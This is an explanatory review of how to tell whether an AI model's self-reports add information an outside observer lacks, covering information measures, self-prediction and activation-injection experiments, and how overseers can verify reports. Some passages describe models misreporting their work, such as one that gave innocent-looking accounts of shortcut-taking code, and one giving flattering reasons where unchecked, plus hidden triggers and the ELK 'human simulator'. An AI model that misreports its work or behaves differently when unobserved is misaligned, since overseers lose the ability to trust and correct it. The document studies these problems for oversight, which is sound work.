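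Estimating V-information requires a sample of questions with known target facts. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error, but it is loose for small samples. If forecasts stay between 1% and 99%, one part of the bound is about 1.1 bits for 1,000 questions at 95% confidence, but the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question is at most 1 bit. Reducing that part to 0.1 bits would take about 130,000 questions.

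In practice, researchers train one predictor with the reports and one without, then compare their losses on new questions. With 1,000 new questions, the sampling error in the 0.27-bit example would be only about 0.05 bits either way. But the comparison covers only the two trained predictors, so if the one without the reports is worse than the best predictor in V, the reports will look more valuable than they are.

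### A string that reveals nothing

A report can be unpredictable without containing any self-knowledge. Suppose a model's weights contain a secret 128-bit seed. Whenever someone asks the model about itself, it prints a million bits from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a short seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from random bits. An outsider without the weights would need only the seed, about 128 bits of extra information, to reproduce the string. But they couldn't learn from the string which requests the model would refuse.

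Measuring a simulator's error in bits doesn't show whether an answer contains information about the model. Hu and Vadhan generalise a theorem about short answers that look more random to efficient observers than they are. If a one-bit answer is fully determined by the input but looks like a coin toss to those observers, every efficient simulator falls short by essentially one bit of relative entropy. This holds whether or not the answer is about the model. Conditional V-information separates the two cases because its definition includes the fact to be predicted. Earlier sections described a model that uses a secret cipher to decide which requests to refuse and predicts its refusals perfectly. Its reports give one bit per question to an outsider who could otherwise only guess. The pseudorandom string gives zero bits because it is unrelated to the refusals.

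Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate structure that an observer can learn from material that only looks random to it. They consider programs that assign probabilities to the data and finish within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

length of P in bits + average loss of P on the data

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, and the remaining loss is its time-bounded entropy. If the seed is random, the million-bit string has only 128 bits of Shannon entropy, but if the generator is good, the string's time-bounded entropy is almost a million bits for observers limited to polynomial time. The string's epiplexity is close to a small constant, because a very short program that treats every bit as a coin toss is nearly the best available.

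Their experiments with cellular automata show the difference. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at every step according to their own state and their neighbours' states. Language models were trained to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, under three rules that differ only slightly as programs. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models quickly learned the whole pattern, so epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and almost all the information counted as time-bounded entropy. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation, so epiplexity was high, with some randomness remaining.

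High epiplexity isn't evidence of self-knowledge either. A model that answered questions about itself with chess games would produce plenty of learnable structure. To apply these measures to self-reports, researchers should use the model's behaviour as the data and have the observer try to predict it with and without the reports.

This comparison can reveal a benefit that V-information doesn't measure. Suppose the best description of a model's behaviour on 100,000 requests uses a 5,000-bit predictor with a loss of 0.61 bits per request. With the reports, a 100-bit predictor achieves the same loss. If V includes the longer predictor and the reports can't improve on it, their V-information is zero. But using the shorter predictor still makes the total description 4,900 bits shorter.

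Such a saving would be hard to measure. A simple estimate of epiplexity uses the area between a neural network's loss curve during training and its final loss. Finzi and colleagues describe a more rigorous method, in which one network learns from another's synthetic data, but it takes two to ten times as long. The simple estimate is typically several times larger than the rigorous one, though the two usually rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally gives a signal that takes little compute for each batch of training data, so developers couldn't easily train a model to maximise epiplexity directly.

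### Explanations that give the answer away

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) used conditional V-information to score rationales, the sentences in which a model justifies an answer. For a question about where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", a vacuous rationale would be "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", which only restates the question and answer. REV compares two trained predictors, one that sees this restatement and one that also sees the rationale. A positive score means the rationale adds support for the answer, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it doesn't support the answer. On a set of commonsense questions, vacuous rationales got low REV scores but scored quite highly on two older measures based on accuracy.

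REV measures whether a rationale supports an answer, not whether it describes how the model reached that answer. Human-written rationales scored highest in the same test, although their writers knew nothing about the model. A rationale for a wrong answer can also get a positive score.

Another problem is that the restatement already contains the answer, so a predictor that sees it may have almost no uncertainty left for a good rationale to reduce. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that REV could then rank rationales in the wrong order. The test questions included whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, for which the useful facts are that he is a person and that people can ride horses.

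| Text | REV score | RORA score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Restated question and answer | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The RORA method uses a small model to find words in a rationale that give the answer away, creates versions of the rationale with those words changed, and trains the final predictor to ignore them. Adding the answer to the relevant facts then barely changes their score.

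This correction suits explanations but not predictions of behaviour. If a model's self-report is that it would refuse a request, the words that reveal the answer are the information the overseer wanted.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

Simulatability is the improvement in an observer's ability to predict a model after reading its explanation. In an example from *Would this change your answer?*, Gemma-3-27B described code in which the call randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. The model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in one of 30 runs. An explanation that mentioned the misleading names would have helped an observer predict this change.

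*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how much explanations help an observer predict the output they accompany. To correct for explanations that reveal the output, it calculated the gain in accuracy separately for those that do and those that don't, then averaged the two gains equally. If 90 of 100 explanations reveal the output and raise accuracy by 40 points, while the other ten raise it by five, the ordinary average is 36.5 points and the corrected one is 22.5. The corrected score is undefined if every explanation reveals the output.

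Newer studies avoid much of this problem by telling the observer the model's original answer and asking about a related case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. In most of the datasets, the two cases differed in at most two details, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Five other models tried to predict the answer to the second case with and without the explanation for the first. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

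(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 85% would score 50%. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model, which corresponds to scores of 11% to 37%. The average score was 43% for diabetes cases but only 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. About 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors in this way.

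These scores overstate self-knowledge, because an explanation can help even if its writer has no special knowledge of the model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Qwen 3 models, for example, scored 34.2% with their own explanations and 31.2% with the substitutes, so another model's explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Some of the rest may come from a model's access to its own chain of thought, although the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce one before answering, also had a small advantage.

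Other measurements suggest that the gain depends heavily on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped users predict news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compared human and AI judges on 50 questions with seven variations each, and its results were also positive, according to Mayne and colleagues.

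Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that helps another model predict their answers. Training raised the score by about 35 points when the task was to detect the influence of a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but it raised accuracy by about two points on more general variations of a question. The improvement with cues that argued for an answer did not carry over to cues that argued against one. A model may therefore learn to report one kind of influence without becoming much better at explaining its answers.

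The same test can score information that doesn't come from a self-report. In *Would this change your answer?*, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of changes to a prompt, with or without one of three tools that translate a model's activations into descriptions. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually included both the relevant prompt detail and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other.

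### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it needs | How to estimate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge complexity | A formal description of the conversation | Mathematical proof | Counts information unrelated to the model |
| Conditional V-information | Known target facts and a set of allowed predictors | Losses of two trained predictors on new questions | Too high if the predictor without the report is weak |
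| REV | Answers with rationales | Losses of two trained predictors, both given the restated answer | High for good arguments that didn't influence the model |
| Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy | A large dataset and a time limit | Neural networks' loss curves | Structure may have nothing to do with the model |
| Simulatability | The model's answers to related questions | Observers' accuracy with and without the explanation | High for explanations that any capable model could write |

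Conditional V-information seems the most useful of these to an overseer, because it accounts for the target fact, the information the outsider already has and the limits on the outsider's computation. But another model's statement about the first model can also reduce the outsider's uncertainty. To isolate what the model itself contributes, researchers can give the outsider the other model's statement before the self-report. Suppose the outsider answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time alone, 80% with the other model's statement and 85% with both. If its forecasts are calibrated and equally confident on every question, the two statements together add about 0.27 bits per question, of which the self-report adds about 0.11.

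Researchers can also calculate the gain for each question and average it over one topic, such as requests about weapons. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cautions that this average is not the V-information for the topic, because the predictors learned from the full range of questions. To get that figure, an overseer has to train new predictors, with and without the reports, on questions about that topic alone.

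## What have experiments with outside observers found?

Most experiments that compare a model with an outsider report accuracy instead of bits, so the accuracy test can be applied directly to their results. After training, some models have predicted their own short answers better than other models trained on the same records, in a few cases by more than ten percentage points. The advantage often disappears on broader questions, or when the outsider is closely related to the model or has access to its activations. Some experiments that appeared to show an advantage did not include an independent outsider.

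A weak outsider casts more doubt on positive results than on negative ones. If a model beats a weak outsider, a stronger outsider might still match it. But a model that does no better than guessing has no advantage over any outsider, since even a weak outsider can guess.

### Predicting short answers

In 2024, Binder and colleagues set the pattern for later studies. Each model had to predict some property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as the answer's second character or whether it favoured the more wealth-seeking of two options, without first writing out any reasoning. A different model learned to predict the same properties from an equal number of examples. This outsider could read the prompt but could not submit it to the first model. The final test used kinds of tasks that neither model had seen in training.

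GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, up from 32.6% before training, while Llama 70B predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so greater general ability cannot explain both results. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. However, GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

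The models also seemed to have information about their less likely answers. Binder and colleagues trained them only on the most likely answer to each prompt, then compared their predicted probabilities with how often each answer occurred in 20 runs. When the task was to continue a list of animals, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training one model to predict another reduced the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained nothing about the less likely answers, so this result fits the idea that the models simulate themselves.

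In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This evidence is indirect because the experiment did not compare GPT-4o with an outsider.

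*Introspective Coupling* (2026) found a limit to this effect. While Qwen3-8B's behaviour was changing, the researchers trained it to explain how hints influenced its answers, and they controlled what share of the training explanations were true of its current behaviour. When at least 70% were true, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or below, they fitted neither well.

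Binder and colleagues also report clear failures. The models struggled to predict the third word of an answer, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They could not tell when a user's opinion would bias their answers. Training them to predict themselves did not consistently improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge, including one in which copies of a model had to coordinate.

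Even the successes would disappear if the outsider could submit the prompt and read the answer.

### Explaining internal computations

Li and colleagues used two tests in which a model had to predict how an experiment would affect its own answer. In one, they gave the model an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome, and recorded whether and how its answer changed. In the other, they added a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question and recorded how the answer changed when they removed the hint. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict the results for itself and for the other model.

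| Experiment | Model being predicted | Exactly right about itself | Other model exactly right about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Replacing activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Before this training, both models were right about themselves less than 10% of the time. Their advantage in the first test did not depend mainly on reading the replacement activations. When the researchers left the activations out of the question, Qwen was still right about itself 59.9% of the time and Llama 45.2%, both better than the outsiders that were given the activations. Each model may instead have been better at predicting how it would complete the sentence. An outsider allowed to repeat the experiment would be right nearly every time.

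On the third task, describing what features of the activations encode, the choice of outsider mattered even more. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, about six points more than Qwen3-8B. But two close relatives did just as well as Llama-3.1-8B. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, and a version with extra training to follow instructions scored 77.1. Gemma-2-9B scored only 43.5% on its own features, while its instruction-trained relative scored 57.1% on them.

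Qwen3-8B was a particularly weak outside observer when the task was to describe Llama's whole activations, scoring 21.1 to Llama's 49.7. A simple lookup, which repeated the description of the most similar feature in the training set, scored 38.9. Llama therefore led the lookup by about 11 points, compared with about 29 over Qwen. Small differences on these tasks also need caution because the scoring was imprecise. When a person checked 100 descriptions that had scored zero, only about a quarter were clearly the model's own mistakes.

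### A broader test without an advantage

*Would this change your answer?* used the same pair of models as the hint test but found no advantage. The models judged claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change some behaviour, such as an error in describing a piece of code. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. Each predictor trained on 23,944 claims. The test used 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama.

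The researchers suggest that self-prediction may be fragile, and note that Binder and colleagues found no advantage on hints with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They also suggest that broader questions may need more training before an advantage appears, because both models must first learn how the target generally behaves.

The earlier advantage was also less consistent than it appears from the scores for exact answers. Li and colleagues separately scored how well each predictor predicted whether the answer would change at all, a yes-or-no question closer to the one in *Would this change your answer?* On this measure, which balances the two kinds of errors, Qwen scored 87.0 and its outside predictor 70.5, but Llama scored only 74.2 against 71.3.

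Claude Opus 4.8 was an additional outsider. It was given the same transcripts but no training on the target model. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On new claims, models trained to predict themselves scored within 0.03 of Opus. One of these models, Qwen3.5-397B, has about 50 times as many weights as Qwen3-8B, so the lack of an advantage was not limited to small models.

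The comparison with Opus gave mixed results on hints. In one test, people described a dispute and the user gave an opinion about who was at fault. After its training on general claims, Qwen3-8B was right about the effect of that opinion in about 87% of cases, compared with 78% for Opus. When the hints were about multiple-choice questions, Qwen was right in 65% of cases and Opus in about 83%. Qwen's higher score in the first test doesn't show much, because Opus had no examples of Qwen's behaviour to learn from.

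### Temperature and hidden labels

In the temperature experiment described earlier, Song and colleagues gave the outsider exactly the text that the model had, and neither did better than chance. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 2, but the comparison used only sentences written at 0.5 or below, or at 1.5 or above, which should have made the two groups easier to tell apart. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) also did no better than when they saw their own sentence in a separate conversation.

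The outsiders in this test were not especially strong, since they had no training on sentences with known temperatures. But the models performed at chance, so a stronger outsider could only have widened the gap in the outsider's favour.

Ji-An and colleagues' experiment, in which a model has to predict labels derived from its own activations, seemed more promising until Singh and colleagues retested it. In one version, a classifier produced the labels after learning to separate descriptions of ethical and unethical actions by reading the model's activations. The model could therefore get most labels right by judging whether the actions were ethical. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The classifier still gave each sentence a definite label based on the activations, but the label had little to do with ethics. The models' accuracy fell close to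 what they would have got by always choosing the more common label.

This shows that the original success depended on the meaning of the text. It is weaker evidence that models cannot read their activations, because an arbitrary pattern across thousands of numbers is hard to learn from a few hundred examples. An outsider given the activations might also have struggled with so few.

### Noticing altered activations

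Several groups have repeated Lindsey's experiment, in which a researcher adds a concept's activation pattern to a model and asks the model whether it notices anything. In the original, Claude models sometimes detected the pattern and occasionally named the concept. According to Ferrara, they never reported a pattern in 100 runs without one.

In the basic version of this test, the question is the same whether or not anyone has altered the activations. An outsider that sees only the question can do no better than guess, however much computation it uses, so a model that reliably detects alterations does better than this outsider. If an outsider also has the weights and can see the activations, it can recompute what the activations should have been and find every alteration.

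Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Excluding incoherent answers, Qwen noticed 3.6% to 53.9% of injections and Llama 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer altered. There were no false alarms in 30 unaltered runs of Qwen and 50 of Llama. At these rates, if half of all runs contained an injection, Qwen would be right 77% of the time and Llama 66% at their best layers. However, with so few unaltered runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

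Some of the reports seem to have had little to do with noticing an injection. At many layers, the altered Qwen model was as likely to say that a different model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald then concentrated on layers where this happened less. Even there, at one setting, Qwen said in 29% of runs that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so some of the effect remained.

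The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen named it correctly at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the models had detected part of the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but cannot identify it.

The question about a different model is a useful control, but the same altered model answers it, so there is no independent outsider. A better test would be to show an unaltered model some ordinary text written by the altered one. A model tends to talk about a concept injected into it, so the unaltered model might name the concept more often than the altered one does.

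Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. In some runs, they did not change the activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these runs as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama did about as well as guessing, and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened.

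On this version, a simple outsider should beat Llama easily, because anyone who reads the prompt can identify the manipulated runs. If the three kinds of runs are equally common, an outsider who identifies those and guesses between the other two will be right 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among all three.

### Present in the activations, absent from the answers

Ferrara tested eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion weights and made more than 78,000 measurements. None of the models distinguished altered from unaltered runs. The most precise result was an AUROC of about 0.5007, from 11,216 pairs of runs of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison of all eight models also found no effect, but it was much less precise because it had only 508 usable pairs.

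The models failed even though their activations contained the information they needed. A simple classifier, trained on 144 examples of activations and tested on 48 more, was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75% for Mistral at the altered layer, and made no mistakes at the deeper layers Ferrara tested. This outside observer had far better access than someone reading the text, but it needed almost no computation once it had the activations.

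Training enabled the model to report this information. After learning from 400 kinds of alteration and an equal number of unaltered examples, Qwen2.5-7B correctly classified 100 runs with alterations it had not seen before and 100 unaltered runs. It would therefore have a surplus of about 50 points over an outsider who saw only the question, but little or none over one who could read the activations. The negative result for the original models thus applies only to what they report without training.

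Before training, Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but it stated lower confidence when its activations had been altered. Its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647, a difference that an overseer who recorded only the yes-or-no answers would have missed.

Ferrara acknowledges that the text-only observer was weak. The plan was to use the best of three observers: an unaltered copy of the model, a stronger model and a classifier trained on the model's visible outputs. However, the main results use only the unaltered copy. In the version where the model answers before doing its task, this observer could see only the task prompt because there was no output yet. No model beat this observer, though doing so would have been little evidence of self-knowledge.

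The estimate also depends on how the study treats answers that do not follow the required format, though the models gain no useful advantage either way. Ferrara left out pairs containing such answers. Counting those answers as reports of no change would have moved the estimate from slightly above chance to clearly below it.

### Predicting one's own mistakes

A separate question is whether a model can predict its own mistakes better than an outsider can. Binder and colleagues describe an experiment by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) in which two models learned from the same data which questions one of them could answer. The model predicting itself gave somewhat more accurate probabilities than the other model did. Lederman and Mahowald, however, cite a study by Song, Hu and Mahowald in which some smaller models failed to introspect about their knowledge of language.

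A model often can't predict its own mistakes much better than an outsider can, because many questions are hard for every model. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model answers 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones correctly. An outsider who can tell them apart, and predicts success on every easy question and failure on every hard one, is right 87.5% of the time. Even a model that predicted its own mistakes perfectly would do only 12.5 percentage points better. Blandfort and Pawar's results on their difficulty test, described earlier, suggest that the gap may often be small.

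An outsider can also detect a model's mistakes without knowing anything about the model, as long as it sees the model's answer and knows the correct one. A positive result therefore means more when the outsider is at least as good at the subject as the model, since a much weaker outsider might lose only because it doesn't know the answers.

### Frontier models without special training

Naphade and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, without training them to predict themselves. The tasks included predicting a particular word in their answer, predicting their choice in an ethical dilemma and identifying which of five similar questions had led to an answer. In another task, a model wrote clues from which a fresh copy of itself had to guess a secret word. Models generally did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021).

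This study's result is weak evidence under the accuracy test because the outsiders had no training on the model they were predicting, and the main comparison used their average score instead of the best one. Some of the model's advantage could come from familiarity with its own usual style, which an outsider could learn from examples.

GPT-5.2 was also asked to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in the ethical dilemmas after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to those later choices than the answers it gave when asked to choose immediately. This suggests that it had some information about the effect of its own reasoning. But the experiment compared only GPT-5.2's own answers, so another model might have predicted its choices equally well.

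The leading models of late 2026 are newer than all the models that reported on themselves in these experiments. Their self-reports may be better, but the outside observers available to an overseer have improved too.

### Which results count

The table applies the accuracy test to the main results. A dagger marks figures calculated by assuming that each kind of run is equally common. "One run" means one answer from the outsider, after any training. Even where the outsider and the model had the same number of training examples, they could differ in size and in how much computation they used. Binder and colleagues and Li and colleagues came closest to measuring how accuracy changes with budget, by varying the amount of training data.

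| Study and target fact | Outsider's access | Outsider's budget | Model against outsider | Does the model have a surplus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues: a property of GPT-4o's answer | Prompt and records of behaviour | 30,000 training examples, one run | 49.4% against 36.6% | Yes, unless the outsider may submit the prompt |
| Li and colleagues: effect of a hint on Qwen3-8B | Prompt and records of behaviour | Same training examples, one run | 83.4% against 58.1% | Yes, unless the outsider may repeat the experiment |
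| Li and colleagues: meaning of Llama-3.1-8B's features | Features and example descriptions | Same training examples, one run of a close relative | 76.2 against 77.1 | No |
| *Would this change your answer?*: effects of prompt edits | Transcript and records of behaviour | 23,944 training claims, one run | About equal | No |
| Song and colleagues: sampling temperature | Prompt and sentence | One run, no training | Both near chance | No |
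| Singh and colleagues: labels based on activations | Text and example labels | Same number of examples, far less than one run | About equal | No |
| Singh and colleagues: injection, manipulated prompt or neither | Prompt | Very little | About 33% against 67%† | No |
| Lederman and Mahowald: injection in Qwen3-235B, best layer | Question only | Any amount | 77% against 50%† | Yes, but not if the outsider has the weights and activations |
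| Ferrara: altered activations, no special training | Activations | 144 training examples, far less than one run | Chance against 75% to 95.8% | No |
| Ferrara: altered activations, after training | Question only | Any amount | 100% against 50%† | Yes, but little or none if the outsider has the activations |
| Kadavath and colleagues: which questions the model can answer | Questions and records of results | Same training data, one run | Model somewhat better calibrated | Possibly, but calibration is not accuracy |
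| Naphade and colleagues: several kinds of behaviour | Task text | One run, no training | Model better on average | Unclear, because the outsiders were weak |

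## When can an overseer rely on such a report?

In several experiments, a model's reports about itself were more accurate than those of any outsider the researchers tried. An overseer who has to act on the model's next report needs to know more than that. Three properties matter:

- Information: with the report, the overseer can reach better conclusions about the target fact than without it.
- Truth: the report is correct.
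- Disposition: the model would also report correctly in the other situations that matter to the overseer, including those where nobody could catch a false report.

The simulation test shows only whether reports carry information that an efficient outside simulator could not supply, so reports can pass it and still be false. If the model that uses a secret cipher to decide which requests to refuse always reports the opposite of what it will do, every report is false, but an overseer who reverses them can predict the model perfectly. These reports pass the look-alike version of the test even if the distinguisher sees the target fact. The accuracy version rejects them, but it can still accept reports that are often false. A report can also be true and add nothing, such as a chatbot's statement that it would refuse to help build a bomb, which an outsider could have predicted.

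Disposition is harder to test. A model rewarded for giving its real reasons whenever trainers could check them might learn to give the most flattering reason in all other cases. Researchers can measure a surplus only on questions with known answers, where this model would do as well as an honest one. Even a model that never misstates the information it has can be wrong, for example because it relies on an outdated note about its weakness in tax law.

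### The redundancy dilemma

The report is largely redundant if an overseer has the matching budget, at which some outsider is as accurate about the model as the model itself. Asking the model may still be worthwhile because it can take far less computation, as in the earlier example of the 100,000-token conversation.

If the overseer lacks the matching budget, the report may add a lot, but the overseer can't check it by working out the answer independently. The reports that would help most are therefore the hardest to check this way.

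An overseer who can't recompute every answer may still be able to recompute a few, and can check some answers without recomputing them.

### Later behaviour and random samples

An overseer can sometimes check a model's prediction about its own behaviour by waiting to see what it does, such as whether it refuses a request it said it would refuse. Over time, these checks build up a track record. This doesn't help if the first wrong prediction does irreversible harm, or if the situation never arises. It also reveals little about the model's reasons. If a model rejects a loan and says it ignored the applicant's postcode, the rejection doesn't show whether that is true.

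Alternatively, the overseer can spend a large budget on a random sample of reports. If a fraction p of all reports is false, the probability that n full checks find at least one false report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of reports are false, an overseer who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. If all 60 turn out to be correct, the overseer can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the rest are false. Detecting a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 checks, and a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

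Suppose one check takes 2,000 times as much computation as one report, and the model makes 10,000 reports. Checking 60 of them takes 12 times as much computation as producing all 10,000, whereas checking every report would take 2,000 times as much. But if 5% of the reports are false, the sample will catch only about three of the 500 false ones, and the overseer will act on most of the rest without knowing they are false. Sampling estimates how often reports are false, but it can't show whether a particular unchecked report is true. Where a single false report could be disastrous, the overseer should check a larger share of the reports, or all of them.

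The overseer should also pick the sample only after the model has reported. For the same reason, the verifier in the graph protocol chooses its challenge only after the prover has committed to a graph.

### Answers that are easy to check

Some facts are hard to find but easy to verify. Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials*, gives the example of a route that visits every point of a graph exactly once, which anyone can check by following it.

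A self-report can be easy to check even when it would be hard to produce from outside. If a model reports that a certain sentence makes it reveal its confidential instructions, the overseer can add that sentence to a request and see whether the model reveals them. Finding the sentence without the model's help might have taken millions of attempts. If a model reports that it treats two job applications differently when only the names differ, the overseer can confirm this by running the model once on each.

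An overseer can often easily check reports about completed work too, by looking at the work itself. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher tested Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic released in November 2026, on programming tasks that offered tempting shortcuts. The model's accounts of its solutions looked so innocent that the researcher at first suspected the graders of wrongly marking the solutions as cheating. But the numbers in the code differed slightly from those the model had reported, and the differences affected what the solutions did.

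Reports that something is absent are much harder to verify. Wang's survey notes that nobody knows whether every graph without such a route has a short proof of that fact. Similarly, an overseer can confirm that a model has a hidden trigger from one example, but can't rule one out that way. Overseers usually want to know that a model has no dangerous behaviour, but the reports they can check easily are mostly reports that it has some.

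### Proofs that a computation was run

Interactive proofs can establish some claims of absence, such as that two graphs are not isomorphic. A related field, verifiable computing, lets someone with a weak computer delegate work to a powerful server and receive a proof that the result is correct. Many of these methods represent the computation's steps as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the server falsifies a step, a check at a random point will almost certainly expose it. With a degree of one million and 2⁶¹ possible points, the chance of missing the difference is less than one in a trillion.

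Wang's survey explains that the sum-check protocol, an early method, could require an impractical amount of work from an honest server. The later GKR protocol keeps the work polynomial for both sides, and the survey describes it as the foundation of the most recent systems.

Such a proof could certify that the stated weights, input and seed produced the self-report. It would protect a customer against a developer who secretly substituted another model or edited the answer. But it would not show whether the report is true.

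Certifying the target fact itself is more useful. A developer could run a private model on a request and prove to an auditor that the model refused. The same method works for any precisely defined fact about the model's internal state, such as whether a certain activation exceeded 3. In these cases, the auditor doesn't need the self-report.

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed in 2024 to train models to prove their own answers to a verifier. One of their examples was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, a model could answer 18 and supply the numbers 4 and −5 as proof. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that

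4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The verifier doesn't have to trust the model, because no model could give a valid proof of a wrong answer.

All these methods require a formal definition of the claim. One exists for "I refuse this request when run with these weights and this seed", but not for "I intend to follow your instructions", because there is no agreed formula for determining what a model intends from its weights and activations. Researchers could choose a substitute, such as following instructions in 99% of a fixed list of situations, and prove that. The overseer would still have to judge how much the substitute reveals about intention.

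### What the model knows and what a person would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about how to get true answers from an AI when people can't check them. Its example is a system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast people would approve of. Some actions could tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The paper therefore adds a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

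People can train the reporter only on cases that are simple enough for them to know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that as its answer.

An honest reporter and a human simulator disagree only when the video would fool a person, and the training data can't include such cases. If people label some training cases wrongly, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical model of this kind that assures its user it is completely honest. When the user asks for a superintelligent insight, the model blames all problems on people the user already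 dislikes.

The human simulator resembles the simulator in cryptography, since both produce an answer from what the receiver already has. It has no surplus over an outsider who sees the same video and reasons as a person would. The direct translator has a surplus in exactly the cases where tampering would fool people. Researchers could therefore use the accuracy test to tell the two apart, but only if they knew the truth in some of those cases. They could create such cases by tampering with the camera themselves, much as Lindsey altered activations, but this would cover only the kinds of tampering they had thought of.

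Christiano and colleagues deliberately ask about plain facts in the outside world and avoid questions about what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. Many self-reports concern those questions, so an overseer must also define what counts as a right answer.

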